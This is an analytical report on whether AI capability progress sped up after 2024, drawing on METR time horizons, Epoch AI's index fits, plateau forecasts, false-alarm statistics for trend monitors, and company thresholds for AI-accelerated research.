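Faster assessments sometimes covered less. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out seven days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, before the model's weights were public. The two institutes tested only hacking, and the model's place on the trend chart depended on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. These results showed that K3 was behind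 the best models at hacking, but they were not enough to estimate its general capability.

A lag measured in months can also miss a widening gap in capability, which would occur if American progress sped up and Chinese developers stayed eight months behind. CAISI's scale could in principle reveal such a change, because it puts models from different dates on one chart. But CAISI fitted trend lines to the American and Chinese frontiers and did not test either for a breakpoint.

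## The acceleration found in later data

METR and Epoch AI tested whether the trend had changed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published on 19 March 2025, introduced the time horizon and gave the first published hint that it had. METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but warned that recent models might be a better guide to the future than older ones. When METR fitted a trend to models from 2024 and 2025 alone, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks was about two and a half years earlier.

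Kwa and colleagues estimated a long-run doubling time of 207 days and a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models. A later version of their paper added o3, which was further above the long-run trend than chance would likely explain (p = 0.006). The real change was probably larger than the difference between the two estimates, because the 2024 models also shortened the long-run estimate.

Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled even faster, about every 70 days. METR suspected this was partly an artefact of the time estimates for those problems, which leave out the hours an engineer needs to learn the code and so make the short tasks look much shorter than they are.

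At first, only six data points supported the faster estimate, according to the LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The faster trend held up after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026. The essay puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with 3.3-fold a year under the old estimate of a doubling every seven months.

### Fitting a line with a bend

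Epoch AI launched its Capabilities Index in October 2025, which gave analysts a second long series to examine. In December, Ho and colleagues published a test for acceleration based on the same method. They used piecewise linear fitting, which draws two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

t is the date and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before T, so the score rises by b each year until T and by b + c each year afterward. A computer finds the a, b and c that minimize the total squared error for each of many values of T, then keeps the combination with the smallest error.

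Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. They counted an acceleration as detected only if the ratio passed 2, so this result fell just short. But the rule also gave frequent false alarms on simulated data, so a ratio slightly above 2 would not have been conclusive either.

They also extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 to see how well it would have predicted the following year, and it would have been slightly too low. They deliberately chose the worst date for a forecaster, just before reasoning models arrived and began setting all the records.

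Epoch AI applied the same kind of fit to its index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record, and those 17 scores determine the result. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85 (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

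The two results are one piece of evidence, because they rest on largely the same scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the index. At that ratio, slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 units a year convert to 8.4 and 16.4 points a year.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI had to check whether the improvement justified the extra parameters. It used two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which combine a measure of error with a penalty for each parameter, so lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, while the straight line scored 48.8 and 50.4. When Epoch AI repeatedly drew new datasets at random from the original, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% on BIC. This is good evidence for the bend, but it isn't conclusive.

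The oldest scores are the least reliable. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the record jumps from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher to 118.6 for GPT-3.5, and Gopher's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023. But this early jump makes the old trend steeper, so it probably hides some of the later acceleration.

### Eight curves, judged on what came next

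Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April, went further by comparing eight possible shapes for the trend:

| Curve | How progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, a separate one for the rest |
| Piecewise line | Constant rate, with at most one bend |
| Log-augmented line | Rate rises, but ever more slowly |
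| Quadratic | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rate rises as a fitted power of time |
| Exponential | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Progress heads for infinity at a fixed date |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

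Epoch AI used cross-validation to avoid favoring curves that only fit past data. It fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. The broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or using all the main numbered releases from three big labs.

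Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023. The curve that fit those three best used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. In it, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, the single straight line fit best.

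The test provides stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for the shape of the change. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one. The reasoning split also had an advantage because it used information about which models were reasoning models, while the other seven curves used only dates.

By September 2026, Epoch AI had enough new scores to measure the two groups again. The record for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

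The record for reasoning models rose at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This favours one lasting increase in speed over the curves in which progress keeps accelerating.

### How long the finding took

| Published | Evidence for a faster trend | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
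| 19 March 2025 | METR: possible speed-up, based on few models | 6 |
| December 2025 | Ho and colleagues: 1.95 times faster, just below their threshold | 15 |
| January 2026 | METR's update: faster trend holds with longer tasks | 16 |
| 16 April 2026 | Epoch AI: speed-up on three of four measures | 19 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI: 14 points a year for reasoning models, 6 for others | 24 |

METR's hint that progress had accelerated came 188 days after o1-preview and 345 days after the breakpoint that Epoch AI later estimated. Later evidence supported the hint, so the correction lag for the claim of acceleration is 188 days. A formal comparison of several measures took 581 days to appear.

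### Did progress speed up before o1?

The fitted breakpoint comes five months before o1-preview, and even the end of its 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is more than three weeks before the model's release. This timing does not fit the usual explanation, that the arrival of reasoning models caused the acceleration.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the method. The two lines have to meet, so the fit cannot show a sudden jump. If scores jump in September, the second line has to start climbing before then to reach them.

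Epoch AI's separate trends for reasoning models and other models show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the trend stood at 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for the others. The lines cross in early February when extended backwards. A continuous fit could therefore put the bend in April even if nothing changed until September.

The 17 record scores also can't separate April from September with any confidence. The last row below is a refit of Epoch AI's published scores, with the bend fixed at o1-preview's release:

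| Line | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bend | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Bend where it fits best, 8 April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Bend fixed at 12 September 2024 | 3 | 44.0 | 46.5 |

The September bend fits slightly worse but needs one fewer parameter, because its date doesn't have to be estimated. The April bend scores slightly better on AIC, while the September bend scores slightly better on BIC. Epoch AI's fit to METR's time horizons also supports a later date, putting the break in October 2024 with a speed-up of 40%.

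Even so, non-reasoning models seem to have started improving faster before o1. In Epoch AI's later data, the highest score among these models barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). Over the next year it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. About a third of the 11-point rise had happened by June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

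The flat year may be partly an illusion, because GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its rivals and its score is uncertain by several points in each direction. Some of the later gains may also have come indirectly from reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, learned from a model in the R1 series.

Epoch AI also notes that "reasoning" is an imperfect label, because developers began using more inference compute and reinforcement learning during the same few months. Reinforcement learning can improve a model that never writes out a long chain of thought. Reasoning models probably explain most of the acceleration, but the data don't show that all of it began with o1-preview.

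### A jump or a faster climb

A single large step can look like a faster trend, especially soon after it happens. o1 brought such a step in September 2024, when the gap between the two trends was 4.7 points, equal to almost nine months of progress at the old rate.

If the step had been the only change, the record would have risen from 137.3 at the old rate and reached about 148 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so roughly 14 points of the rise since o1-preview came from faster progress after the step.

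This argument holds only if a point on the index represents the same gain in capability at 160 as at 130, which critics of capability indexes dispute. METR's measure has a similar problem between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The leading models crossed most of that range in 2024, so some of the apparent surge could come from the tasks rather than from faster progress. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024, and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of almost 30 minutes in October.

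Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures on all the tasks, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the acceleration in METR's chart should also appear in the abilities. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how people interpret individual horizons but don't dispute the growth.

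### Where the gains lie

A stronger objection is that the three measures that showed acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where labs have concentrated their efforts and computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML's lack of acceleration doesn't clearly confirm this, because WeirdML also involves code that a computer scores. The main difference is that models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a set-up that labs have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores for earlier models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

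Kwa and colleagues tried to check whether their tasks were too tidy. They rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is mildly reassuring, although even the messy tasks had automatic scoring.

Their review of failed attempts gives some idea of what had changed. The most common fault in 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 of them, compared with only 2 of 32 failures by o1. o1 gave up too early more often, 16 times to GPT-4's 8, though it was failing at harder tasks. The ability to recover from mistakes should be useful well beyond mathematics, but it doesn't guarantee equal gains on work that can't be scored automatically.

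The same set of test runs can support two different conclusions about acceleration. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research, while a separate coding agent carried out the work. It compared 20 models with human experts on eight tasks.

One of their measures was how much less computing a model needed than the best expert to reach the same result. That advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, a nearly fivefold acceleration. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

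This break came more than a year after o1, so it isn't further evidence for the 2024 acceleration. But it shows why agreement across several measures, as in Epoch AI's April test, is stronger evidence than a sharp bend in just one.

### The case for a plateau

If reasoning caused the acceleration, progress might slow once developers have exhausted that idea. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued for this possibility on 9 February. They divided METR's time horizon into a contribution from the base model and one from reasoning:

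horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The two γ values are fitted constants. The last term is zero for models without reasoning. Base and reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve over time and eventually level off. Each curve is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its maximum.

Because the two contributions multiply, a new technology can sustain growth just as the gains from an old one level off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves looks roughly exponential until the last curve starts to flatten. On this view, METR's steady trend came from successive breakthroughs and will end if no new one arrives.

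Their fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. They also fitted a single S-curve to the whole series, which had already passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

The single S-curve had by far the smallest average squared error, 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This gap overstates the S-curve's advantage because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which lets the newest models dominate the result. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes counts 100 times as much as missing a 4-minute horizon by 2 minutes, although the second error is much larger in proportion. METR had fitted its curve by minimizing proportional errors.

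The same comparison also shows how much the fitting method mattered. An exponential version of the two-part formula had an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. It should have been able to fit at least as well, because METR's curve is the same formula with γ₂ set to zero.

METR's more basic objection to S-curves is that the early part of one looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and did not claim to have disproved continued exponential growth.

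The LessWrong essay on METR's January update made the milder prediction that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Developers can quickly multiply spending on something that takes up 1% of a budget, but not on something that takes up half.

### How the plateau forecast has fared

The single S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though its interval ran from under 2 hours to about 20 hours.

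METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. Its horizon was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had forecast a record of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and the record had reached half of that by February. The author doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess how long some of them take people. But the true figure would have to be far lower to be consistent with a ceiling of four and a half hours.

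The two-part forecast is harder to test because METR's series stopped before July 2026, when the plateau was due to become visible. When METR added a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, treat that as the end of the chart.

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on Epoch AI's index on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by 13 August. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July. By 13 August the trend had reached 164.5, two points above the record.

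Those 65 days without a new record are weak evidence of a plateau. Reasoning models had earlier gone 96 and 104 days without one, and 162.5 was still within the trend's 90% prediction interval of 161.2 to 169.9.

The plateau model also allowed the reasoning term to double after its inflection point, which could nearly double the time horizon. By Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two measures, a doubling of the time horizon equals about 4.5 index points. On the existing trend, the index would not have risen that much until about October, so scores up to August could not have distinguished slow growth towards a ceiling from ordinary variation.

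Other evidence counts against the plateau more clearly. OpenAI's published losses show pretraining progress speeding up about sevenfold in February 2026, whereas Ge and colleagues' fit had the growth of base models peaking in November 2024 and slowing afterward.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results include models newer than any in Epoch AI's August data. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the leading human expert with less than half the compute, and the three-month doubling trend showed no sign of levelling off. Choosing good experiments is a different skill from completing long software tasks, so these results are only indirect evidence about the time horizon. Still, if progress had generally plateaued from July 2026, such gains should have been harder to find.

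## How quickly and reliably a monitor can detect an acceleration

METR reported the first hint of a faster trend six months after o1-preview, and Epoch AI published its formal comparison of several measures 19 months after. A monitor with the right tools in place from the start could be quicker. Ho and colleagues tested how much quicker on synthetic data, where they knew whether and when progress had sped up. Their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within a few months, but it also raised many false alarms.

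### Testing the method on invented models

The simulations worked as follows:

1. Ho and colleagues invented hundreds of models (600 in their example) with release dates scattered over ten years. Each model's true capability followed a rising line, plus some random noise. On a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the line suddenly became twice as steep.
2. They invented 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old rate.
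3. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, using the sigmoid equation to turn capability and difficulty into a score. They discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.
4. They set the true capabilities aside and estimated them again from the scores alone, as a real monitor would have to.
5. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, as in their analysis of the real data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold, such as 2.

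A doubling in the pace of progress is hard to see at first because it adds little. Ho and colleagues based their simulated trend on the 0.55 units a year they had measured for real frontier models. One month after a doubling, a typical new model is about 0.05 units above the old trend, which is no more than the random noise in their example. After three months, the gap is 0.14 units, nearly three times the noise.

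The method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, even when progress became four or eight times as fast, possibly because the fit needs several models from after the break, however steep the new line is.

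Ho and colleagues then ran the method on data with no acceleration. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. The method places a bend in the trend wherever it best fits the data, so a chance run of strong models can easily look like a faster trend.

A monitor would also rerun the test as new models came out, and each run would be another chance for a false alarm. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for repeated checks on growing data. In the meantime, they recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

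### What one alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled, and that the method catches 90% of real doublings. Both figures are assumptions. In 1,000 such situations, progress has doubled in 100, and the method raises an alarm in 90 of them. In the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 38% produces 342 alarms. Only 90 of the 432 alarms are real:

chance of a real doubling after an alarm = 90 ÷ (90 + 342) = 21%

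The alarm has doubled the probability of an acceleration, but it is still more likely that nothing has changed. The probability would be 42% at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations (14%) and 16% at the highest (54%).

The method gives no alarm in 10 of the 100 cases with a real doubling and 558 of the 900 without one, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a doubling from 10% to under 2%. This kind of test is better at ruling out a doubling than at confirming one, provided that it really does catch 90% of them.

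A second signal helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table assumes that every signal has the same 90% detection rate and 38% false-alarm rate:

| Evidence | Chance that progress has doubled |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% |
| One alarm | 21% |
| Two independent alarms | 38% |
| Three independent alarms | 60% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats 70% of the first's false alarms | 25% |

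The last row is more realistic, because measures of AI progress share many of their sources of error. For example, an alarm from Epoch AI's index would add very little evidence to one from Ho and colleagues, because the two measures share most of their scores.

METR's time horizon is a better second signal because it uses METR's own tasks. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Two accurate measures of the same thing would also agree, so this doesn't prove that the two have the same errors. But both test the same companies' models and include a lot of programming. If companies suddenly concentrated on programming, both trends could bend upward even if other abilities improved no faster.

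A modest increase in training aimed at particular benchmarks could also look like an acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results the leading labs had published than on benchmarks the labs had not reported. The difference could be due to chance, but it is almost as much as a doubling of the rate of progress would add in three months.

More independent evidence would have to come from outside public benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, including time horizons, private tests and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Those accounts also contain errors, but probably different ones from the benchmarks.

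### Why 2024 took longer than the simulations

The simulation started with a working index and every score already available. Epoch AI launched its index 13 months after o1-preview's release, so no version of this test could actually have detected the acceleration in two or three months.

Monitors also lacked some of the data at the time. Seventeen of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, more than two-fifths of the total, came out after o1-preview. Some of the evidence now available on what the 2024 models could do therefore comes from tests that did not exist when those models were released.

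The simulations included many more useful models than a real monitor gets. They had about 60 models a year, all close to the trend and therefore close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's real data, only 17 models set a new record in four years, about one every three months. Two to three months after the break, a real monitor would typically have had one new record, which is not enough to distinguish a single large step from a faster trend.

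The simulations always included benchmarks of suitable difficulty because new ones got harder on schedule. In 2024, however, leading models had nearly saturated MATH and GSM8K, and the simulations' own rule would have excluded their 1% and 2% scores on FrontierMath.

This problem persists. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to Anthropic's version of the index, explains that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score more uncertain.

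Even with all the data from 2024 and 2025, the test is inconclusive. The historical ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, and it dropped to about 1.7 when Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023. A threshold of 1.5 would have detected the change in both cases but would also have caused more false alarms.

### Finding the cause is a separate task

A bend in the trend shows that progress has sped up, but not why. Companies and governments care about the cause because AI systems might start to speed up AI research, which would produce better systems that speed it up further. More staff, more compute or a new training method could produce the same bend without that feedback loop.

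In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a slope-ratio test adapted from the one by Ho and colleagues. The test used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the card, progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which earlier model marked the breakpoint. The choice of breakpoint therefore determined whether the measured speedup reached a doubling.

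Anthropic accepted that Mythos was above the earlier trend but attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Its main evidence was that staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffolding.

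Anthropic's explanation may well be right, but outsiders can't check it. The company was judging its own model, and it conceded that the basis for its judgement was hard to make clear to others. It had previously used a more objective set of automated research tasks, but recent models had passed the thresholds on almost all of them. In February 2026, Anthropic had already warned that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for automated research.

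The system card presents the overall trend as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, on the grounds that if progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. This works only if nothing else is slowing progress down. If AI tools doubled the pace of research just as new ideas became twice as hard to find, the trend would stay straight and the test would miss a major change in how research gets done. Anthropic considered such a case in July 2026 and decided that it would not meet the company's threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out.

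*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) suggests two checks that could help identify the cause of an acceleration. If scores on tests of AI research skill also rise unusually fast, AI-driven research is a more likely explanation. If the compute used for training or experiments jumps at the same time, the extra compute may be the reason. The paper adds that faster progress could justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because other risks, such as AI-assisted hacking, would arrive sooner.

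### The thresholds that companies and researchers have proposed

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two conditions for a "dramatic acceleration". First, general AI capabilities must improve at double both the expected rate and the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Second, automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

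Anthropic has revised this wording repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. Because of diminishing returns, it expects productivity would have to rise much more than twofold for progress to double. The July version notes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's criterion, which Anterola and colleagues quote, is a model that makes a generational improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is taking four weeks to make a step like the one from o1 to o3. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

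Anterola and colleagues propose one rule that all three companies could accept: a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They calculate it from a company's capability scores:

speed ratio = (gain in score ÷ time between releases) ÷ baseline rate

Three months at five times the usual speed produces 15 months of normal progress, a gain of 12 months. A year at double speed also gains 12 months, so the rule requires the same total extra progress as Anthropic's, but in three months instead of a year.

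Mythos did not cross this threshold. It scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier, so the rate of improvement was 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year that Anterola and colleagues used.

That result depends heavily on the baseline, which runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and so already includes the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI put progress before April 2024 at 8.3 points a year. Against that rate, Mythos would have a ratio of about 5.3 and would cross the threshold, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic and Epoch AI use different sets of benchmarks.

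The same criteria can be applied to 2024 itself:

| Criterion | Speed required | Result for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2 times the earlier rate | Narrowly missed |
| Anthropic | 2 times, plausibly because of automated research | Speed borderline, no sign of the required cause |
| OpenAI | 5 times the pace of 2024 | Impossible, since 2024 is the baseline |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster, because of AI | Speed arguable, no sign of the required cause |
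| Anterola and colleagues | 5 times trend for three months | Missed, at about 3.3 times |

The last figure compares GPT-4o, from May 2024, with o1-mini, which OpenAI released four months later. They scored 1.77 and 2.16 on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, a gain of about 1.17 units a year. That is about 3.3 times the earlier trend of 0.352 units a year. For the ratio to reach five, GPT-4o would need to have scored lower than the original GPT-4.

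None of the criteria would clearly have flagged the acceleration in 2024. That is the right result for the companies' thresholds, because they are meant to catch AI speeding up its own development, and Ho and colleagues attribute the faster progress to reasoning models. But a government that wanted to know whether dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner than it expected would have needed a more sensitive test.

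A fivefold threshold should cause fewer false alarms than a twofold one, but it would miss a doubling no matter how long it lasted. At Anterola and colleagues' baseline of about four points every three months, a doubling would produce a gain of about eight points in that time, while a fivefold acceleration would produce about 20, far more than the usual uncertainty in a score.

In all these tests, a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help with it, so any speed-up it causes will appear only in its successors' scores. Companies can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold, and they suggest outside audits as a remedy.

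### Should an alarm trigger a response automatically?

The argument for automatic triggers is that a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to carry on. Anterola and colleagues want shared thresholds that outsiders can check, partly because vague thresholds let companies weaken their safeguards while claiming to meet similar commitments.

Anthropic originally made a commitment of this kind. The first version of its policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 version moved away from this promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that some people will be upset but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

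Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. Crossing the threshold for automated research now leads to measures such as an outside review of Anthropic's risk report if the company has redacted important information from the public version. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

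In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute their significance when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one led to a dramatic policy change.

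Sarma and colleagues still want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without human help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revisit their assumptions without committing them to a particular policy. They also consider yearly assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

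The false-alarm figures support this distinction. With a 21% chance that an alarm is real, there are 3.8 false alarms for every true one. An automatic response makes sense only if its benefit in a real case is at least 3.8 times the harm it does in a false one. Rerunning tests or asking companies for their compute records could easily meet that standard. A long pause in development might not, unless further evidence first made a real acceleration much more likely.
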